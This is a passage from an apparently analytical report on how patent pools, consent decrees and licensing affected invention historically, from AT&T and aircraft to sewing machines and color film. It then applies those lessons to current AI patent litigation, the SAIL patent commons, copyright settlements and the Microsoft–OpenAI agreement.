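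The 2017 version puts the increase at 17 percent over five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of it. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, old companies. Before the decree, AT&T had charged between 1 and 6 percent of a product's net sales price, with lower rates for licensees that offered their own patents in exchange. Start-ups had few patents to offer, so they were less able than large companies to get the lower rates.

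This result is consistent with the finding that cheaper transistor licenses made no difference. The decree removed both the royalty and the need to bargain with AT&T, and bargaining may have been the greater obstacle for a small company. Transistor companies already had access to the patents before their royalties fell. The 17 percent is also separate from the transistor's success. AT&T received its basic transistor patents in 1950 and later, too late for the main sample, and Watzinger and colleagues confirm that transistor patents do not drive the result.

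Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them, and a citation does not show whether the later invention was valuable. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

### Free patents, but no customers

About 42 percent of Bell's patents had their main use in telephones and telegraphs. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents in that industry. In the version of their paper published in 2020, they again concluded that the decree produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

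A telephone maker needed buyers as well as patents. After 1956 a new company could use Bell's existing telephone inventions for free, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. Few companies had a reason to invent a better telephone, because customers had little use for one they could not connect.

The other 58 percent of the patents covered fields such as measuring instruments, computers and industrial machinery, where AT&T did not control the buyers. A start-up could improve a Bell invention and sell it to anyone. The decree also barred AT&T from entering the start-up's market, which may have encouraged some investors as much as the free patents did. Watzinger and colleagues treat the ban as preserving the status quo, since AT&T was not active in those industries. But a company planning a new product also has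 to consider future competitors, so the 17 percent is best read as the effect of the whole decree outside telephones.

AT&T's own inventors built less on its patents after the decree, but this drop was smaller than the increase outside the company. They also focused more on telecommunications, the only business still open to the company. Watzinger and colleagues think the decline was small because AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its investment in the telephone system. A company that relied on patent income to fund research would probably have cut back more.

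### Atomic energy: keeping the technology inside the state

Congress had made the opposite choice for atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of the country's fissionable material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. The act barred patents on inventions useful only for making this material or for atomic weapons, and it cancelled existing ones and compensated their owners. The commission also controlled the release of technical information, and passing on secrets carried severe penalties. A private company therefore could not buy a license, design around a patent or learn the methods from a published document. AT&T worked on nuclear weapons at Sandia, but only as the government's contractor. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and patent civilian uses of atomic energy, but it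 kept the ban on weapons patents, which is still in force.

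## Did sharing patents slow invention or concentrate markets?

The German chemical patents and AT&T's patents became available to outsiders on equal terms, and invention rose afterwards. Patent pools, by contrast, mainly share patents among their own members. Economists have found that invention slowed after the sewing machine makers pooled their patents in 1856, and on average after 20 American pools formed in the 1930s. The evidence on the aircraft pool is more mixed. There is little sign that it concentrated the industry, since fewer companies ended up making engines, which the pool did not cover, than airframes.

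### Sewing machines: invention moves elsewhere

The sewing machine pool appears to have discouraged patenting, especially by its own members. In theory, it should have encouraged invention, because it ended the lawsuits between the main patent owners and made nine essential patents cheaper to license. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) compared invention before, during and after the pool. It also measured how many stitches machines could sew per minute, which does not depend on anyone's decision to apply for a patent, and reached the same conclusion.

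Invention might have slowed anyway once engineers had solved the main problems. A second study, *Patent pools and innovation in substitute technologies* (Lampe and Moser, 2013), makes this explanation less likely. It compared the pool's technology with sewing methods its patents did not cover. Invention in these substitutes increased substantially, and new companies turned to them even though they were technically inferior. Outsiders had good reason to do so because they faced higher license fees and a greater risk of being sued than pool members.

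### Twenty pools from the 1930s

President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal exempted most American industries from antitrust law between 1933 and 1935, and strict enforcement returned only after 1938. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) examines 20 pools that formed between 1930 and 1938, for products as different as Phillips screws, dry ice and color film. Twelve began with two members, and none with more than five.

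The study covers 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948. Lampe and Moser compared 433 patent subclasses that contained pool patents with 828 related subclasses that did not. Patent examiners had identified the related subclasses by cross-referencing the pool patents. For example, they filed the Phillips screw patent under threaded fasteners and cross-referenced it to equipment for making them. A change in the demand for screws should affect both subclasses, but only the fastener subclass contained a pool patent.

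The two groups had followed similar trends before the pools formed. Afterwards, a pool subclass produced 0.355 fewer applications a year for each pool patent it contained, or about one fewer every three years. That is 14 percent of the average of 2.47 applications a year. The journal version (Lampe and Moser 2016) gives the same percentage. The decline averaged 9 percent in the first five years and 17 percent after that. A statistical method designed for counts gives a smaller overall decline of 9 percent.

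These averages hide a large difference between subclasses, which depended on who had owned the patents:

| Pool patents in the subclass | Subclasses | Yearly applications before the pool | Yearly applications after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patent | 327 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Several patents, one owner | 68 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| Several patents, competing owners | 38 | 4.20 | 2.60 |
| None (comparison group) | 828 | 2.70 | 2.94 |

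In the 38 subclasses where a pool combined competitors' patents, annual applications per subclass fell by an estimated 1.89 relative to the comparison group, or 56 percent of the average. The estimates for the other pool subclasses were small enough to be due to chance. All the pool subclasses could benefit from fewer lawsuits and simpler licensing, but only these 38 lost competition between the patent owners. This is the best evidence that weaker competition caused the decline. But the sample is small, and these subclasses had the most patenting to begin with, so patenting in some of them may have been about to slow anyway.

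About 97 percent of the patents came from outside the pools, so the common explanation for the decline, that members stop inventing because they can use each other's work for free, cannot be the main one here. When Lampe and Moser removed the members' patents from the data, the decline was still 14 percent.

The court records suggest that outsiders feared being sued. Two makers of furniture slip covers formed a pool in October 1938, filed their first lawsuit nine days later, and had sued four competitors by 1941. Three companies that made a radio tuning part set up a $9,000 fund for lawsuits. A pool of oil pump makers sued a newcomer in 1948 for selling a cheaper and better pump than theirs. An inventor who improved on a pool's product could therefore expect to face all its members in court.

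### What patent counts miss

Patenting can fall without invention falling. Companies obtain some patents mainly to have something to trade if a rival sues them, and a pool can make these less necessary. Lampe and Moser checked for this by giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. Most of the decline remained, at 11 percent instead of 14, though the missing patents were probably a little less important than average.

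Patent counts also leave out inventions that companies keep secret, and they do not show whether patented inventions reach customers. The color film pool shows why this can matter. Technicolor dominated the business with a camera that ran three strips of film at once and added about 30 percent to the cost of an average movie. Technicolor and Kodak were each developing single-strip color film for ordinary cameras. They pooled their patents in June 1934, and the research slowed. Until 1945, their agreement also barred Kodak from commercially processing the kind of single-strip film that studios would have used.

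The government sued Kodak and Technicolor in 1947, and consent decrees in 1948 and 1950 made both companies license their patents. Kodak spent more than $3 million on color film research in 1948, at least a fifth of what it had spent since 1921. It introduced a single-strip film for professional filmmakers in 1950, and an improved version met the major Hollywood studios' standards in 1952. The share of American movies made in color rose from one in five in 1950 to one in three in 1952 and 58 percent by 1954. Studios were also losing audiences to television by then, which gave them another reason to switch besides cheaper film.

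In the film subclasses, patenting fell by only about 4.5 percent for each pool patent. Patent counts may not capture the full effect, since filmmakers may have waited years for cheaper color film.

Results from later pools also vary. Lampe and Moser cite research that found less invention in optical disc drives after a pool formed, but more in compact discs. New companies entered open-source software at a slightly higher rate in the fields where IBM had contributed patents to a pool.

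### The case against the aircraft pool

In 1972 the Justice Department sued the Manufacturers Aircraft Association and 20 aerospace companies, including Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. The department claimed the companies would have done more research without the patent pool. In 1973 Donald Baker of its antitrust division called the agreement "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others."

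Suppose, for example, that a better wing flap would cost $1 million to develop and would be worth $400,000 to each of five manufacturers, or $2 million in total. A company that had to share the flap for free would get back only $400,000, so it would have no reason to develop it. With an ordinary patent, it could charge the other four $200,000 each and come out $200,000 ahead.

The companies settled in November 1975 by agreeing to dissolve the association and cancel the agreement, so no court decided whether the government was right.

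Bittlingmayer thinks it was wrong. The pool's arbitrators could award a royalty for an expensive or unusually important invention, which would cover a case like the wing flap. Many smaller inventions come out of a company's ordinary design work and need no extra reward. The companies could also compete on price, new models, and parts of the aircraft that the pool did not cover. Bittlingmayer supports this with each manufacturer's share of the aircraft in service with American passenger airlines:

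| Year | Douglas | Boeing | Lockheed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0% | 19.0% | 8.0% |
| 1944 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| 1956 | 46.5% | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| 1965 | 26.8% | 36.2% | 17.6% |

Manufacturers' shares of the airline fleet changed quickly, which suggests that they had not agreed to stop competing. Airlines keep aircraft for years, so shares of new sales must have changed even faster. But the table also shows that one company could supply almost the whole fleet while the pool was in force. It cannot show how quickly aircraft would have improved without the pool.

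Bittlingmayer's patent figures are less convincing as a reply to the government. Between 1968 and 1972, pool patents made up 121 of 1,548 new American aerospace patents, or 7.8 percent. Their share rarely exceeded 20 percent even in narrow fields, although it reached 35 percent in one helicopter subclass. The pool clearly did not control most aerospace invention, but the government complained that pool members had too little reason to invent. If that was true, their share of new patents would likely be low.

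Airliners also improved greatly while the pool existed. The cost of flying one seat one mile in a piston-engined aircraft fell from more than 4 cents in the 1930s to about 2 cents in the 1960s, even before adjusting for inflation. Much of the improvement came from engines, which the pool did not cover.

### Airframes and engines between the wars

*Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2019) compares airframes with engines. It uses technical measures of the aircraft, such as weight per square foot of wing and engine power relative to engine weight, instead of patent counts.

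In the early 1920s, an American company that designed a military airframe had almost no way to stop others from building it. The patent pool let competitors use the company's patents, and even companies outside the pool could use them on government work. Congress, angry about wartime profits, also required the military to ask for competing bids before ordering aircraft in quantity. The lowest bidder got the order, and the designer received a small fee.

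The Glenn L. Martin Company lost an order for 200 of its own bombers to Curtiss because Martin had included its design costs in its bid. Curtiss then lost $180,000 designing a navy aircraft and offered to build the planes for $32,000 each, but Martin won the order with a bid of $23,000. The head of Curtiss said companies were cutting back their experimental work because of such losses.

A 1926 law left a loophole that let the military negotiate directly with the designer. From 1926 to 1934, the army's air arm bought $38 million of equipment through negotiated contracts and $750,000 through competitive bidding. A company with the best design could now expect to build it. The position of engine makers did not change, because they had always been able to use their patents and had few competitors.

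Before 1926, American airframes generally improved more slowly than foreign ones, but afterwards they improved faster. By contrast, the power-to-weight ratio of American engines improved more slowly after 1926, and companies developed far fewer new liquid-cooled engines, which were important for fighters. Hanlon and Jaworski think this was because the military had a fairly fixed budget. When airframe makers could charge more, the military bought fewer aircraft and therefore fewer engines, so engine makers had less to gain from a new design.

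The main difficulty with this study is that much else happened at about the same time. Congress opened airmail to private carriers in 1925, and Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927 set off an aviation boom. Hanlon and Jaworski answer that the military bought most of the high-performance aircraft they studied. The comparison with other countries, mainly Britain, also helps rule out scientific advances available to everyone. It helps less with changes that affected only the United States, but a general American boom should have helped engines as well as airframes.

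The study shows that weak rights over a design can discourage companies from improving it, and the pool was one reason those rights were weak. But the study does not measure the effect of the pool, which was in force both before and after 1926. American airframes improved quickly after 1926 even with the pool in place, so a company apparently did not need a patent it could enforce against competitors, as long as it could expect to get the production order for its own design.

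The engine results also complicate a test of Katznelson and Howells's hypothesis that the pool depressed invention. If weak airframe rights left more money for engines, the pool may have helped engine makers. In that case, comparing airframe patents with engine patents after 1917 would overstate the pool's harm.

### Did the pools concentrate their industries?

By 1977 the four largest American aircraft makers accounted for 58.5 percent of the industry's shipments. Aircraft engines had no patent pool, yet a handful of companies made most American engines by the mid-1920s, and two of them, Wright and Pratt & Whitney, dominated the business after 1929. If the pool had been the main cause of concentration, airframes should have been more concentrated than engines.

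Government orders mattered more, because they determined which companies could afford to develop new aircraft. Boeing made two-thirds of its sales to the government between 1927 and 1933, and Douglas more than 90 percent. The two companies then produced the airliners that transformed commercial flying in the mid-1930s. The navy also used its buying power to keep the engine market open. It encouraged former Wright employees to found Pratt & Whitney in 1925 because it did not want to depend on Wright.

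Large companies also had a cost advantage, whatever the patent rules, because larger orders spread design losses over more aircraft. The $180,000 that Curtiss lost on its navy design would have added $9,000 to the price of each aircraft on an order of 20, but only $900 on an order of 200.

Mergers removed some of the remaining competitors. After 1926, airframe and engine companies could both charge well above cost, and Hanlon and Jaworski found that the companies merged in the pattern they would expect in that case. Two companies that sell parts of the same product at such prices can earn more by merging, as in Cournot's example of copper and zinc. Stronger rights over designs therefore gave these companies a reason to merge, although the stock market boom of the late 1920s also made mergers easier to finance.

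The pools of the 1930s more likely protected existing concentration than created it. The three companies in the radio parts pool made more than 75 percent of American output when it formed in 1934, and the members of the dry ice pool also had about 75 percent of their market. Lampe and Moser measured patents, not market shares over time, so their study cannot show whether these shares would have fallen without the pools. The lawsuits against newcomers suggest that the members thought their shares might fall.

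### Which terms predict harm

Researchers have not been able to test each term of a patent pool separately, because harmful terms often appear together. The clearest warning sign is that a pool combines patents from companies that were competing to improve the same technology. Detecting this requires examining the patents themselves, not just the contract.

Restrictions on prices, output or markets are the next most worrying. A 1933 pooling agreement among five machine tool makers assigned different kinds of machine to different members. In 1935 Bendix agreed not to sell its aircraft carburetors in Europe, and its European partners agreed to stay out of the United States and Canada. The Hartford-Empire pool, whose machines made 94 percent of American glass containers, set production quotas and kept its licensees from adopting competing technology. The companies could have used each other's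 patents without these restrictions.

The effect of requiring members to share future patents is harder to judge. Sixteen of the 20 pools from the 1930s had this requirement, but invention clearly declined only where the pools combined competitors' patents. The automobile and aircraft pools had similar rules. A company that must share every new patent has less to gain from an expensive invention, but without the rule it could withhold a new patent and restart the dispute. The aircraft pool used arbitration to set awards for important inventions, which was a reasonable compromise if the awards were large enough to cover the cost of the inventions.

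American officials have changed their minds about these rules. Clarkson and Newberg describe the "Nine No-No's", nine licensing practices that the Justice Department said in 1970 would nearly always cause antitrust trouble. The second was requiring licensees to hand over future patents. The department began to question the list in the early 1980s. Under guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission in 1995, the agencies are immediately suspicious of pools of substitute patents, but are unlikely to challenge pools of complementary or blocking patents unless other terms raise prices or reduce output.

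Open membership makes a patent pool less of a threat to competition, because a newcomer can join instead of facing its members in court. The aircraft pool admitted reputable manufacturers on published terms, while most of the 1930s pools were agreements between two or three companies. Even an open pool may be of little use to inventors who do not manufacture anything, as was the case with the aircraft pool.

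If a patent pool charges outsiders higher royalties than members, outsiders may turn to inferior technology, as companies outside the sewing machine pool did. A royalty on every unit can also discourage members from cutting their prices. Free licenses avoid both problems but leave an inventor with less to gain from a patent, so they work best where companies can earn back their research costs through sales. Clarkson and Newberg found only five surviving pools in 2017 that were not built around a technical standard, and all five were royalty-free.

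## Which intellectual property agreements and lawsuits bear on control of AI today?

Patents have so far had little effect on who may build AI, although companies own tens of thousands of them. In April 2026, while lawsuits over AI patents were still rare, five companies launched a scheme to share theirs. Copyright has had more effect. Authors obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and record companies used lawsuits to change what AI music services offer. Rights to the technology of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depend largely on a contract with Microsoft that the two companies rewrote in April 2026.

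### Thousands of patents, few lawsuits

The US patent office granted more than 32,000 patents in 2025 in the class that covers neural networks and machine learning, up from 426 in 2008. Patent owners filed only 53 lawsuits over patents in the class in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). That is about one lawsuit for every 600 new patents, though some of the suits may concern older patents. Many of the suits were unrelated to chatbots, including ones about detecting vaping and analyzing heart scans.

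Alexis Cohen, the patent lawyer who wrote the article, expects many more suits because smartphone litigation also took several years to build up. Cohen's firm could profit if companies prepare for litigation, but the prediction is plausible because hold-up works best against a product that already makes money.

Early results may also have discouraged patent owners. Most AI patent cases that have ended in the district courts were settled or dropped, or the defendant showed that the patent was invalid. Owners did better before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a patent office tribunal that mainly considers whether a granted patent covers something new and not obvious. Courts can also reject a patent for claiming an abstract idea, which can include a mathematical method run on a computer, and Cohen concludes that this is the greater danger for AI patents.

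In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patents held that using generic machine learning in a new setting is not enough for a patent. A patent claim on using a standard model to schedule events is therefore weak, though inventors may have a stronger claim if they find a better way to train models.

A chip patent is harder to dismiss as an abstract idea. Robert (2026) reports in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filed three patent suits against cloud companies between May and early December 2026, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. The latest concerns an open-source chip in Microsoft's data centers. MIT does not sell cloud services, so a cross-license like the one between Intel and IBM would be of little use to it, and Microsoft will have to defeat the patent, change the chip or pay. Federal court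 disputes over patents on the most common type of computer memory also rose 119 percent in 2025.

### A claim on the core of the language model

On November 12, 2026, Flinn AI Technologies, a Texas company, sued OpenAI and Anthropic in federal court in Delaware. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* describes patents on "attention", the method a language model uses to determine which parts of a text matter most to one another. The remaining details come from *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis that ChatGPT wrote from the two complaints. Both suits rely on the same five patents. The applications go back to August 2015 and January 2016, but the patent office granted all five in 2025. Flinn also alleges that the patents cover reasoning, memory and AI agents that write code.

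If a court read the patents that broadly, Flinn would have a claim on nearly every large language model, because nearly all use the transformer, an attention-based design that Google researchers published in June 2017. Flinn's applications are older than that paper, but Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already published an attention method for machine translation in September 2014. A claim broad enough to cover attention in general would therefore probably be invalid. A narrower claim might survive but not cover how Claude and ChatGPT work, much as a court upheld Selden's automobile patent but found that it did not cover Ford's engine.

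No court has yet ruled on Flinn's claims, and neither defendant appears to have responded publicly by early December. If Flinn sells no product of its own, the Supreme Court's *eBay* test will make an injunction hard to get, and the companies' main risk will be having to pay a large sum. OpenAI faces a similar suit, which Many Worlds 2T Innovations filed in September over five other AI patents, according to *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026).

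### Rivals share their patents

Anthropic, the drug developer Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) on April 8, 2026. Shared AI License Foundation (2026) also lists eBay and TD Bank Group as board observers, and the payments company Block and the design software company Figma as members. The founders had worked on the plan for about a year, according to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026).

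Members license one another to use their patents in foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The license also covers supporting software, including software for training the models. It is worldwide and royalty-free, but a member cannot transfer it or extend it to another company, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Each member pays $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. Even at the full rate, nine members would pay a total of $225,000 a year, less than half the cost Merges assumed for an average patent lawsuit.

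The license excludes hardware, applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of a model. Microsoft can use an IBM training method in a general model without paying, but it would need separate permission if IBM had patented the chip that runs the model or a version specialized for detecting bank fraud.

These limits help explain why IBM could afford to join. LexisNexis, a legal data company, estimated for Scherer how many of the members' patents would qualify:

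| Company | Share of all qualifying patents | Share of its own patents that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | 31.7% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 0.3% | 41.2% |
| Meta | At most 7.8% | 1.7% |

Anthropic gets access to about 330 patents from the other members for each qualifying patent it contributes. IBM gives up the balancing payment it might have received in an ordinary cross-license, but it keeps more than 95 percent of its patents outside the deal. Microsoft also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it benefits if patent disputes do not interrupt Anthropic's work.

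The size of the shared collection is less clear. Scherer reports that the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. SAIL's own announcement says that they have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019, which may include inventions the license does not cover. (A patent family is a group of patents on one invention, often from several countries.)

SAIL is partly a defense against companies that buy patents in order to sue. A buyer generally takes a patent subject to the licenses the seller has granted. If IBM sold a covered patent to such a company, the new owner could not use it against Anthropic's models. But SAIL cannot protect its members from patents no member has owned. Flinn sued Anthropic seven months after the launch, and MIT has sued Microsoft twice since May.

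### Is SAIL a patent pool?

Scherer says SAIL is not a patent pool, because members pay an annual fee instead of royalties. The law firm CMS thinks it may be the first pool for this kind of AI, and the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk also call it a pool. *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, from the news site ip fray, does not use the word, and the foundation prefers "patent commons".

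SAIL is a patent pool in the usual sense because it makes several owners' patents available together on common terms. It charges no royalties, but the car makers' pool of 1915 was largely royalty-free too. Unlike the MPEG-2 video pool, SAIL does not sell licenses to outsiders. To use the patents, a company has to join and license its own in return.

SAIL also differs from MPEG-2 in that no organization has set a standard way to build a foundation model. A company making an MPEG-2 player had to use certain patented methods, but an AI developer may have several ways to do the same job, so it is unclear how many of SAIL's patents a developer needs. CMS notes that this could change if European bodies write patented methods into the standards they are drafting for the EU's AI Act.

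### Who has not joined

OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and xAI were not members of SAIL in April. The foundation was still seeking members in late May, according to *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026).

Google's absence from SAIL may matter most. Google researchers invented the transformer, and the company received a US patent on an attention-based design in 2019. Google is not known to have sued anyone over that patent, but SAIL's members have no license to it through the foundation.

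SAIL's founders modeled it on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to use their patents against the open-source operating system Linux. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Scherer that SAIL's membership could "snowball", since every new member makes the license more useful. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, is more doubtful because the leading AI companies want to protect their advantages. His objection is serious because AI developers compete to build better models, whereas Linux users depend on the same software.

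Any company can apply to join SAIL if it accepts the terms and is not on certain US government lists of restricted parties. Linda Biel, who manages the foundation, said it had not ruled out Chinese companies but did not want to admit one with "a history of not respecting IP rights". Chinese applicants filed 74 percent of the world's AI patents between 2010 and 2024, according to the Stanford figures that Scherer cites. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer who practices in China, has urged the Chinese government to set up a similar pool.

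The terms are generous to start-ups. A company with few patents gets the same license as Microsoft for at most $25,000 a year. But another member could still sue a start-up over an AI application it sells.

### What copyright owners have won

AI developers train their models on copies of books, articles and recordings. Copyright owners say this requires a license. Developers answer that it is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider factors including the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original.

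Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites and also bought and scanned printed books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He let authors sue as a group over the pirated copies.

About 482,000 books qualified for the group's claim. The law normally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could have owed from $362 million to $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

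In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the authors gave up claims only over its past conduct. The settlement did not license future training, and the authors can still sue over later training or over text that Claude produces.

Two days after Alsup's decision, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) but warned that training without permission would often be illegal. He reasoned that a model could flood the market with competing books. Meta won because the authors had not offered enough evidence of such harm.

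The clearest defeat for a developer came in a case about a different kind of AI, a legal search tool built by Ross Intelligence. Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a license to material from its legal database, Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the trial court's 2025 opinion. Ross then trained its tool on memos that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. Ross closed in 2021, while the lawsuit was still under way.

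On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use. The judges distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, which produces new text or images, so the ruling does not decide the cases against chatbot developers.

The most important of these cases are the suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which a federal court in New York has combined. They were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). One of the publishers, the New York Times, has asked for money and the destruction of models trained on its articles. The judge has discretion over whether to order destruction, which could stop a product as effectively as a patent injunction.

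### Music lawsuits that became licenses

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both services the following month. All three settlements included licenses.

The licenses also changed the services. Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to build a new service, trained on licensed music, that would keep users' songs on its platform. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to limit downloads. The record companies gained a new source of income and influence over what customers could do with the services. Like a field-of-use restriction in a patent license, these terms limit the services to uses less likely to compete with the record companies' own sales.

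### Do these payments protect rich companies?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *AI and Copyright* (2025) that expensive licenses help the largest technology companies keep out competitors, because start-ups cannot afford them. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement payment, for example, was about 12 percent of the $13 billion in new investment it announced in September 2025, days before the settlement terms became public. The same payment would have been 30 times the total funding of a start-up that had raised $50 million.

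But Anthropic was paying $1.5 billion for piracy, and Alsup's ruling left a much cheaper way to train on books. Buying and scanning the same 482,000 books would cost a start-up about $10 million, assuming $20 each. That is still a lot for a small company, but far less than Anthropic paid. The main risk is that a higher court might reject Alsup's view of fair use, which a rich developer could survive more easily than a start-up.

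Some small companies already train their models without relying on fair use. Fairly Trained, an organization that certifies such models, announced its first nine certified companies in January 2024. Most of them made music tools, which need much less training data than a general language model. These companies show that a start-up can sometimes afford licensed data, but not that it could train a rival to ChatGPT this way.

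Judge Chhabria dismissed the idea that rulings for authors would stop AI development. He wrote that developers expected to earn so much that they would find a way to pay. His reasoning does not address the concern that only a few companies will be able to build AI.

The form of the license may matter more than whether developers have to pay. ASCAP, which licenses songs for American songwriters, has operated under a consent decree since 1941. The decree requires it to license anyone who asks, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. Small radio stations pay less than large ones because fees generally depend on revenue. Book and news publishers have no comparable duty to license their work to AI developers.

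A publisher can also refuse to license a competitor at any price, as Thomson Reuters did. The argument about rich companies is therefore a weak criticism of Anthropic's settlement but a much stronger one of exclusive licenses and refusals, which a start-up cannot overcome by raising more money.

### Dividing the rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and owned about 27 percent of it by October 2025. That month, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms under which Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. An independent panel would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

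Under the October terms, Microsoft could sell ChatGPT's models and had rights to their weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. It also had rights to the code for running and adjusting the models. With both, Microsoft can run and modify the models on its own. The American chemical companies that licensed German patents after the First World War had no such access to the original manufacturers' know-how. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until the panel confirmed AGI if that came first. It had no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

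The exclusive rights soon caused a dispute. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at challenging the deal but took no legal action. Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement, as OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27:

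| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, lasting through 2032 | Nonexclusive through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Some products only on Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Microsoft's first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirmed AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total limit |
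| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, up to a total limit that the companies have not disclosed, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so neither company has a financial reason to argue about whether AGI has arrived.

Under the new agreement, OpenAI can sell its models through Microsoft's cloud competitors, including Amazon and Google, but only on terms that OpenAI accepts. Microsoft gave up an important advantage over these competitors, and its shares fell about 3 percent on the news, as The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports. The agreement does not give the competitors, or any start-up, Microsoft's rights to the technology behind the models.

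Microsoft is already using those rights to improve its products. On an earnings call two days after the announcement, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it was building on OpenAI's technology to make its Copilot assistant more accurate and cheaper to run. OpenAI, as a customer and partner, also brought in $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, or about 11 percent of the total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

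The April announcement leaves open what will happen after 2032 to products Microsoft has built on OpenAI's models. It also does not mention OpenAI's confidential research methods, which Microsoft could use until 2030 at the latest under the October terms.

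## How far do the historical cases apply to AI?

The historical cases are a better guide to how governments bargain with AI companies than to what makes those companies powerful. In 1917 an aircraft factory that joined the patent pool could start building at once, but an AI developer with a license to every patent in SAIL would still need chips, data and methods that its competitors keep secret. The US government is also a much less important customer for AI than it was for wartime aircraft, but it still took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

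### What a patent license leaves out

The Wright patent gave its owner a claim on every American aircraft builder, including those who had worked out the controls themselves. By contrast, AI companies get most of their power from computing capacity, training data, unpublished methods and model weights, all of which are hard to obtain. A company can shut out a competitor without going to court by keeping its weights secret.

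Patents were not the only source of control in the older cases either. Westinghouse owned useful radio patents in 1920 but could exchange messages with few foreign stations, because RCA had already signed up most of them. The American dye makers had the German patents but still took years to learn how to use them.

But what a settlement can change depends on where a company's control comes from. The 1956 decree opened AT&T's patents by taking away its right to charge for them. A similar decree against an AI company would leave it in control of its data centers, weights and secrets. To let others build an equivalent model, a court would have to order the company to hand over its weights or explain its training methods, and the recipients would still need chips.

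Patents may matter more where AI is part of a physical product. *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026), a study commissioned by the Japan Patent Office, draws on interviews and finds that companies rarely enforce AI patents aggressively. Kasap expects more trouble in markets such as driverless cars and medical devices, and sees two signs that patent thickets are forming. The first is that a few companies, including IBM, Samsung and Tencent, own a large share of AI patents, but this is weak evidence because fewer owners means fewer licensing deals to make. The second is that American lawsuits are increasing, though they are still rare.

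### Learning from a competitor's answers

Secrecy has a weakness that patents do not: to earn money from a model, a company has to let customers use it, and they can train another model on its answers. In this process, called distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and uses the answers to train a weaker "student". The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers.

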